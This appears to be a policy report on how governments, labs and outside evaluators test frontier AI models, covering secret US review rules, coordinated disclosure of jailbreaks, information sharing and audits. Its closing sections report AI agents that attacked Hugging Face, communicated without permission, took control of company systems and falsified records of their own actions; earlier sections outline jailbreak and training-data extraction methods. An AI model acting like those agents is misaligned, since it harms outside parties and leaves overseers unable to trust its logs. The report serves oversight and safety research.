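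A delay can prevent a useful test. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before its planned launch and the American government uses its full 30 days, UK AISI has five days left for testing. If the model is ready only 30 days before launch, UK AISI has none unless the developer postpones the release. The executive order does not specify whether a foreign government counts as a trusted partner, and Axios reported in August that this was still unclear.

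Britain's access had improved by mid-October. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirming that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it also had access to that model. This evidence doesn't establish whether Britain still has to wait for an American review.

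Narayan was confident about future access but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British policy. A new law could require companies to provide models as a condition of doing business in Britain. Such a law would be harder to enforce against an American company whose government had told it to wait, particularly if the company did not sell the model in Britain.

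### What UK AISI publishes

Publishing test results quickly can help a government warn businesses about new risks, as UK AISI's testing of Claude Mythos Preview showed in April. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the institute published its cyber results within six days of Anthropic's announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company's network. Two days after publication, the government wrote to business leaders about the increased risk and what they should do.

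UK AISI also published the caveat that it could not be certain the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Businesses could therefore take the warning seriously without assuming that every network was defenceless.

Most other European governments had little information about Mythos. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had learned how Mythos worked but had not been able to test it. For the others, UK AISI's published assessment was one of the few sources of evidence from outside the company.

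CEPA credits UK AISI with evaluating more than 30 frontier models and sharing its testing software, Inspect, as open source. The institute also published an account of its own tests that affected outside systems. It keeps some methods and results secret, so it differs from the American government in degree. The White House has withheld even the procedure, while UK AISI usually tries to publish a main result and its limits and to withhold what an attacker could copy.

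UK AISI cannot require a company to provide a model or to stop a release, so, like METR, it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure and make it easier for the institute to publish an unwelcome result.

### Which secrets the dispute is about

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because the tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is convincing for test questions, methods of attack and detailed results. Keeping the exact threshold secret is also reasonable, because a developer that knew it could adjust a model to fall just below it.

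Critics accept much of this. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* supports withholding details that could help an attacker, but argues that the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria are safe to publish. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the rules, the participants and the legal basis.

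Companies' need to protect their secrets does not settle that disagreement. Developers gave UK AISI sensitive material in 2025 because they expected it to keep the material private, and they could expect the same under published rules. Similarly, a bank can show its accounts to an inspector under a law that anyone can read.

The government could publish the rules and still address what may be better reasons for hiding them. A published timetable could show spies when an unreleased model would be on government computers, so the government could leave out the locations and exact dates. Officials may also want to change the process quickly as models improve, so the government could publish a revised version whenever the rules changed.

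Secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to help. Protect Democracy points out that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and independent investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Other evaluators could study what went wrong, but they could not find out whether the government's framework tests for the same problem. They may duplicate the government's work, or they and the government may leave a problem untested because each assumes the other has covered it.

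Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. Customers and investors can penalise a company that ignores a voluntary framework if it is public, and an inspector can enforce a secret framework if it is mandatory. When a framework is both secret and voluntary, a company can leave it without a legal penalty or any public notice. State and EU laws impose some duties on developers, but the public cannot learn from them how the American government reaches its own decisions.

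Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to lead the oversight so that people can see and question it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). That would not be enough by itself, because CAISI is already a civilian body and the White House was reportedly able to stop its publications with an instruction. A law would also need to protect the agency's right to publish.

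A modest first step would be to publish a notice of every review, in the same format whatever the result, giving the model's name, the dates, the types of test and whether the developer made changes. The notice would reveal that the NSA considered the model capable enough to cover, but if the reported definition is right, attackers could already guess that from the model's public benchmark scores.

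### What a government may do with the findings

The White House justifies testing first as a way to secure American systems before other people can use the model. The executive order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. But a list of flaws a model can find in widely used software would help an intelligence agency break into foreign systems as well as protect its own. The NSA does both kinds of work, and its director decides which models the framework covers.

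The order neither authorises nor forbids offensive use of test findings. It makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, but any such requirements would be in the secret framework or in private agreements. No public evidence shows that an agency has used test findings for an attack. Allies still have reason to ask about such use, because their hospitals and power companies run much of the same software and would stay exposed too if Washington kept a flaw secret in order to exploit it.

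Unless a testing agreement restricts how an agency can use a model with reduced safeguards, the agency could in principle also use it offensively for work the developer had declined to support. Anthropic, for example, has set limits on military use of Claude. A clear agreement would allow the agency to use the model only for evaluation, require it to delete the model afterwards and let an inspector check the logs.

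The government has also shown that it can quickly restrict a company's products. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the directive led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The government first allowed Mythos 5 back only for selected partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

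The public record does not show whether a test result prompted the directive. The government may have found a real danger, or its earlier dispute with Anthropic may have influenced the decision. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) warns of retaliation and favouritism. Homeland Security News Wire also raises the opposite possibility, that officials might overlook a serious flaw in a favoured company's model. Outsiders cannot rule out any of these explanations without some account of the evidence and the rule the government applied.

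This uncertainty weakens the argument that secrecy encourages companies to share more. OpenAI gave UK AISI its unfinished safeguards in 2025 expecting help fixing them. A company that fears a sudden shutdown has reason to provide less access, even if the government publishes nothing. The government needs to be able to act on a dangerous finding, but it could reduce this fear by stating in advance which kinds of findings can lead to restrictions, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision.

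## Telling the developer and rival companies about a finding

Usually only a model's developer can repair it, although governments can restrict it. Competitors may also need to hear about a weakness, because their models may share it. Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, and telling others only after a fix or an agreed delay. AI developers have adopted the practice, although it suits some findings much better than others.

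### From discovery to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes it. The company reproduces the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes the finding, often after 90 days, even if the patch is late, because a firm deadline discourages the company from stalling. When several products contain the same faulty code, a coordinating body can warn all their makers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this mainly through VINCE, a platform from Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

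A weakness in a model's safeguards can go through the same steps, with some differences:

| Step | Flaw in a program | Weakness in a model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To the program's maker | To the developer |
| Confirmation | The same input usually causes the same fault | Answers vary, so the developer has to repeat the test |
| Fix | A patch corrects the faulty code | A filter or further training makes the harmful answer less likely |
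| Delay | Until users have the patch | Until the safeguard improves, which may take several attempts |
| Notice to other companies | To makers that use the same code | To developers whose models might behave the same way |
| Publication | Usually the technical details | Often only a general description |

A developer that tries a prompt only a few times may miss a weakness that appears occasionally. A useful report therefore gives the model version, the settings and the number of attempts as well as the prompt.

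Fixes are often partial. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output memorised training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later. They warned that blocking this request would stop one method of attack but leave the memorised data in the model. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that CAISI reported in 2025 was closer to an ordinary software problem. It combined several flaws, and a developer can stop such an attack by fixing any flaw it depends on.

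A jailbreak can also work on models that share no code. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used small open models to find strings of text that defeat safeguards, then tried them on commercial models. The strings succeeded up to about 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% on Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the difference shows why someone who finds a jailbreak cannot tell which other companies need a warning without testing their models.

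An evaluator who finds a weakness may not be free to warn rival companies. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, the work an evaluator produces with an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI would decide whether a competitor heard about the finding. Telling the competitor before OpenAI has fixed its own model would mean more people know how to attack that model, but waiting would leave the competitor's customers exposed. OpenAI could describe the weakness early, in enough detail for the competitor to test for it, and withhold the exact prompt until it has a fix.

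Dangerous capabilities fit the software disclosure pattern worst. A model that can break into company networks may be using the same skills that make it good at ordinary programming, and no patch removes the ability to break in without damaging the ability to program. The developer can add filters, limit who uses the model or postpone its release. Any delay mainly helps outsiders, who can use the time to strengthen their defences.

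The time to act on a finding is limited because other developers soon build models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a UK AISI estimate that models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber ability in mid-2026. If a developer kept a finding about cyber ability private for 12 months, as the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on vulnerabilities allows, anyone might be able to download a comparable model before the developer disclosed the finding.

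### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

*No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) pointed out that in March 2024 companies had no agreed rules on which red-teaming results to disclose, how, or to whom. The Frontier Model Forum spent the following year working with its members' experts and lawyers on rules for sharing between companies. Meanwhile, it also briefed researchers at member companies on Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports about malicious users.

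All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Category | What it includes | Example from red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data and other flaws that compromise a model's safety or security | A way of phrasing requests that gets past a biology filter |
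| Threats | Attempts to get into or manipulate a model without permission, and who is behind them | Signs that someone has tried to use a tester's login |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously | A model completing an attack that earlier models could not |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring systems and checks for vulnerabilities in their own systems. A company could use a rival's list of jailbreaks to train its model to refuse them, but not to make the model more attractive to customers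 in other ways.

That limit is easier to apply to a list of prompts than to knowledge about capabilities. An engineer who hears how a rival's model became good at hacking may learn something about how to train better models in general, and cannot avoid carrying that knowledge into other projects. A company also has little chance of proving that a competitor's later progress came from something it shared for safety reasons. Members may therefore report that a capability exists without explaining how it arose.

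The forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its public accounts do not describe these protections in detail, so outsiders cannot judge how far a cautious company lawyer should rely on them.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. In May, it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

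Neither account gives a total or a specific case, so the claims could describe a busy exchange in which companies warn each other within days, or a few files sent over a year. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a named jailbreak might still work somewhere. But the forum could publish yearly totals for each category, the usual time between discovery and notice, and the number of times a recipient changed a safeguard. Totals covering six companies would help an attacker very little.

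The best-documented use of the channel is against an outside threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on a stronger model's answers without permission. This shows that the channel can work when the same rivals harm every participant, but companies have much weaker reasons to report that their own product failed a safety test.

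According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it.

The forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. A jailbreak that affects several models can therefore still work against other companies' models after all six members have blocked it. But each new participant adds a risk that the prompt will leak, and a company with weak safeguards may have no team ready to act on a warning. The forum could send such companies urgent notices first and give them access to the full collections later.

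### Why competitors may share too little

Sharing a finding helps the other companies in a group but puts the one that shares it at a disadvantage. In a group of six, for example, each member might have one finding that is worth one unit to each of the other five, and might lose two units by sharing it. If all six share, each gains five units and loses two, for a net gain of three. A member that withholds its finding while the others share gains five and loses nothing. If every member reasons this way, nobody shares, so nobody gains. Members that deal with each other regularly can prevent this if they notice who contributes and withhold findings from those who never do.

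Warning a rival can hurt the sender commercially. It can save the rival weeks of work, and it reveals where the sender's own model is weak. If the warning leaks, journalists and customers may treat the most candid company as the least safe one. The legal consequences are harder to predict. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk argued in September 2026 that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Musk was speaking in favour of testing between rivals, but a lawyer worried about that liability might advise against receiving any warnings in writing. That advice would be short-sighted if the danger was real, because a company that received a warning and acted on it could at least show that it had been careful.

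Opinions differ on how far antitrust law is to blame. Just Security calls it a central factor, citing off-the-record comments from developers' employees about cautious in-house lawyers. In late 2024, American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had offered some reassurance. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles a myth, because the authorities have long maintained that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information is lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI thinks none is necessary, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

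Separating warnings from joint decisions resolves much of the disagreement. A notice about a jailbreak closely resembles the cybersecurity information that the authorities have already approved, and the forum's members have exchanged such notices since 2025 without any change in the law. An agreement to postpone releases is much riskier, because courts may treat a joint limit on output as illegal whatever its purpose. Antitrust law is therefore a poor explanation for silence about a specific flaw, though uncertainty about the law can still delay a researcher who needs a lawyer's approval.

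In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would protect companies that share information or coordinate a delay to address listed dangers, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control over AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The Just Security article, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, supports the bill. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, worries that leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead and set rules for everyone else.

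The bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about digital threats. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA) reported in November that the 2015 law was due to expire in December 2026. If it lapses, companies will have less legal protection when they share ordinary cyber warnings, which models are making more common.

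### Whether sharing should trigger a duty to report

The forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports to governments. It argues in its May 2026 brief that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a weakness created a duty to tell a regulator. It also thinks that near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones.

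The argument has some force, because a researcher who sees an odd result should be able to ask a counterpart at another company about it the same day, without first deciding whether it meets a legal definition. But the forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, and its proposal could leave officials unaware of a danger that six competitors know about. Existing reporting duties already miss important events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not think the attack on Hugging Face met the state's severity threshold for a compulsory report.

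Legislators could resolve much of this by tying the reporting duty to the incident itself. A company would have to report a serious incident whether or not it had told its competitors. Companies that received a warning would not have to report another company's incident. For weaknesses below the reporting threshold, the forum could give officials a regular summary with the companies' names removed, so that a regulator could at least see that several developers had the same problem.

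Companies also have reason to hesitate before telling the government, because what they share could become public. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the forum's director asked for clear guidance on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to agencies. A firm promise to keep working exploits secret would address much of this concern, even if the government could still disclose that a company had reported a problem.

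### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further than exchanging notices in 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models, mostly in June and early July. They tested through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send prompts to a model, so neither company saw the other's weights. Each relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

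Both companies published their results on 27 August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. It judged o3 to behave as well as or better than its own models in most respects. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models also resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models.

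Each company published unflattering results about the other and some about itself, which is rare in company reports. The comparisons are rough, because each tester knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. The models were already on sale, so the exercise could not inform the decision to release them. The exercise still showed that two competitors could agree on access and publish their results without waiting for a law or a neutral intermediary.

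Companies can remain commercially suspicious of each other even while they cooperate on safety testing. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid using the model to build competing products, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. A company that tests a rival's model receives thousands of its answers, which could also help to train a copy.

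OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a second agreement, but it stalled in 2026. Under the legally binding contract, each would test the other's commercial models through an API and keep none of the other's data, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Deleting the data would reduce the risk of copying, but it would also destroy evidence that an outside reviewer might need. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, said the two companies had come close to a deal. Ehsan, writing for an investment site and relying on a podcast's summary, adds that they abandoned it for unknown reasons. Liability and fear of copying are plausible explanations, but nobody involved has confirmed either.

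### The proposed American sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in industries such as finance and water already exchange warnings about attacks through similar centres. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first such centre devoted to a technology instead of an industry, and would probably let AI companies compare threats and brief the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

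The last detailed official update came in February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open and no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, had made a similar point, and Meserole later told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new ones.

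Other bodies with similar names or aims have since appeared, which makes the position easy to misread:

| Body | Who runs it | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI-ISAC | Homeland Security, if it goes ahead | Threats to AI systems and attacks that use AI |
| Private AI-ISAC | A non-government group based at Kennedy Space Center, launched in October 2025 | Intelligence about AI threats |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, since July 2026 | Software flaws that AI models find |
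| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | The Open Secure AI Alliance, which announced its plans in August 2026 | Threats involving AI agents |

*Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (AI-ISAC, 2025) announced the private group, and *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the alliance's plans. President Trump's June order created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise flaws. Gold Eagle passes them to software makers through VINCE.

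Gold Eagle and the proposed centre address different problems. If a model under test finds a security flaw in a web browser, Gold Eagle can help the browser's maker fix it. If testers find that the model will attack a browser for anyone who phrases the request in a certain way, the flaw is in the model, and its developer, and perhaps rival companies, need to know. A biology finding would fit neither Gold Eagle nor a centre designed around cybersecurity, so the forum's private agreement remains the main known channel for sharing one between companies. In November, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, but CNA's account of the meeting does not mention the centre.

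### Researchers who have no contract

Many people who find flaws in models work for neither the developer nor an approved evaluator. They may be academics or ordinary users. Developers' terms of service often forbid the behaviour that a test requires, so a researcher who tries to draw out dangerous answers can lose their account and may fear a lawsuit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Because companies cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended users a fair appeal.

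Advance vetting is the safer option for biology and other subjects where one successful answer could do harm, since an appeal comes after the model has given the answer. But it favours people affiliated with a university. A developer can promise only on its own behalf, so a safe harbour would not protect a researcher from prosecutors or from a third party whose systems a test had damaged.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common flaw report that records the model version, how to reproduce the problem, which policy it breaks, how often it occurs and who could be harmed. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as conventional security holes, and a coordination centre would send each report to every company it might concern. The centre would give independent researchers a way to warn every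 member of the forum, whose agreement only lets members warn each other.

Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise legal protection for good-faith security research that follows their policies, and have paid for jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past an unreleased safeguard. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biology and chemistry safety questions with a single jailbreak. OpenAI chose the participants from applicants and trusted researchers, and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

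Such bounties give outsiders permission to test, money and someone to report to, but the developer still chooses who takes part, which model they test and what question they investigate. A participant who notices a different problem, or realises that the winning prompt also works on a competitor's model, may need the developer's consent to tell anyone else.

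## Checking claims that rest on secret evidence

A developer announces that a new model is safe to release and that an outside evaluator agrees. The evidence is confidential, and the developer chose the evaluator and may have paid it. Someone who cannot see the evidence can still ask what the evaluator saw, what the developer could remove from the evaluator's report, and whether the public would have heard about a bad result.

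The value of an evaluator's approval depends on the evaluator's access. In a hypothetical case, one model in ten is unsafe and evaluators approve 95% of the safe ones. If evaluators with deep access mistakenly approve 20% of the unsafe models, their approval lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%. If evaluators who see only what the developer selects approve 70% of the unsafe models, their approval lowers it only to about 8%. Both groups could publish identical conclusions, so readers need to know what access each had.

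### Frontier AI auditing

Accountants read a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally.

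The auditor would read the unredacted evidence and write a full report for the company's board and executives, and sometimes for a regulator. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, with the auditor's statement that the redactions are reasonable. METR already does something similar when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

Such a statement can mean either that the company had a good reason for each cut or that the cuts do not change the conclusion. For example, the company has every reason to keep a working jailbreak prompt secret, but a reader who does not know that the jailbreak exists will think the safeguards are stronger than they are. An auditor should therefore vouch for both points, and should be free to refuse.

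Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
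| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. An evaluator with full access to a model's internals could still provide little assurance about the company without seeing the records of who approved the release. To provide a high level of assurance, auditors would also need to interview staff and see how the company trains its models and allocates its computing power. Since AAL-4 is not yet feasible, even a good audit today cannot rule out that the company misled the auditor.

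The auditor would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would expire when any of them stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model.

The company under audit would often pay the auditor, as companies pay their accountants. To limit the pressure this puts on auditors, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could become auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal.

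### Checking a company against its own rules

A compliance review has a narrower scope. It checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, a published policy that explains how the company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Aidan Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argue that such reviews could make companies more likely to keep their promises and give outsiders some assurance that they have. The drawbacks are the cost, the risk of leaks and the damage to a company's reputation if the reviewer finds a violation. The paper sets out options from minimal to comprehensive, so a company could start with a small review.

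A reviewer can often answer this question from records, such as the date of a test or the name of the person who approved a release. But a company can comply fully with a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

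Many of the commitments are too vague to check. A reviewer can find out whether a company kept a promise to pause development when a model reaches a certain score, but if the company says only that it "may consider" pausing, almost anything it does will comply. Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together without any company breaking its own rules.

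Few of the frameworks provide for independent checks even inside the company. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders have little basis for judging whether the companies' practices are adequate.

The scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or fall short of. They also depend on a demanding benchmark that the authors' organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. But the companies could score much higher by adopting each other's practices, because a framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%.

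METR was one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, which tested the model against the danger thresholds in OpenAI's framework. Its work came close to a compliance review. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the method, but OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope and had to approve the text METR published. A full compliance review would need a reviewer who could pursue problems outside the original question.

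### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the damage had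 spread, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.

The team could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices, and could not search the company's systems or question the main model involved. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

#### Finding out whether the evidence was complete

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which record agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI added about 200 more during the first two-day visit, and the investigators warned in a draft that they did not know how complete the material was. During a second visit, they traced a sample of the agents' messages to find out how many came from agents whose transcripts they had. OpenAI later repeated the analysis on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the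 relevant activity.

OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen with a simple search that the investigators could understand. They took 100 random messages from a separate record of the agents' communications, looked for the agent responsible for each, and found it for 99. With a sample of this size, the true share could be as low as about 95%, still far above the earlier 30%.

Other auditors could use this method, because it tests whether a company has provided everything relevant without requiring unrestricted access to its computers. It works only if the record used for the check is reliable. OpenAI supplied both sets of data, and the agents had gained extensive control of some of its systems before OpenAI copied the messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the record but could not rule it out.

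On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They eventually found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They would have missed it if the investigation had ended after the two days planned.

#### Using the model under investigation to read the evidence

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected any.

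Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. The investigation shows the weakness of this idea, because auditors who cannot read the originals cannot correct the summary. Auditors could reduce the risk by using a model from another developer and checking a random sample by hand. But the company would have to expose its transcripts to a rival's model, unless the auditors could run an open model on the company's computers.

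#### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the main model.

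The report opens with a statement that, apart from the cuts it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is close to the attestation in the auditing proposal, although the statement could cover only evidence the investigators had seen. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

#### How the two accounts differed

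OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and had no mandate to check it. The account covers a longer period, beginning in May, and includes admissions about matters the investigators could not examine. An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI also writes that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the investigators did not test that claim.

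The independent report added much more about the agents' behaviour, including that about 1,200 of them had communicated without permission and about 700 had taken part in the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's account did not give the prompt the agents had received. The investigators did not print the prompt either, but they reported that it told agents to solve each task only in a specified way.

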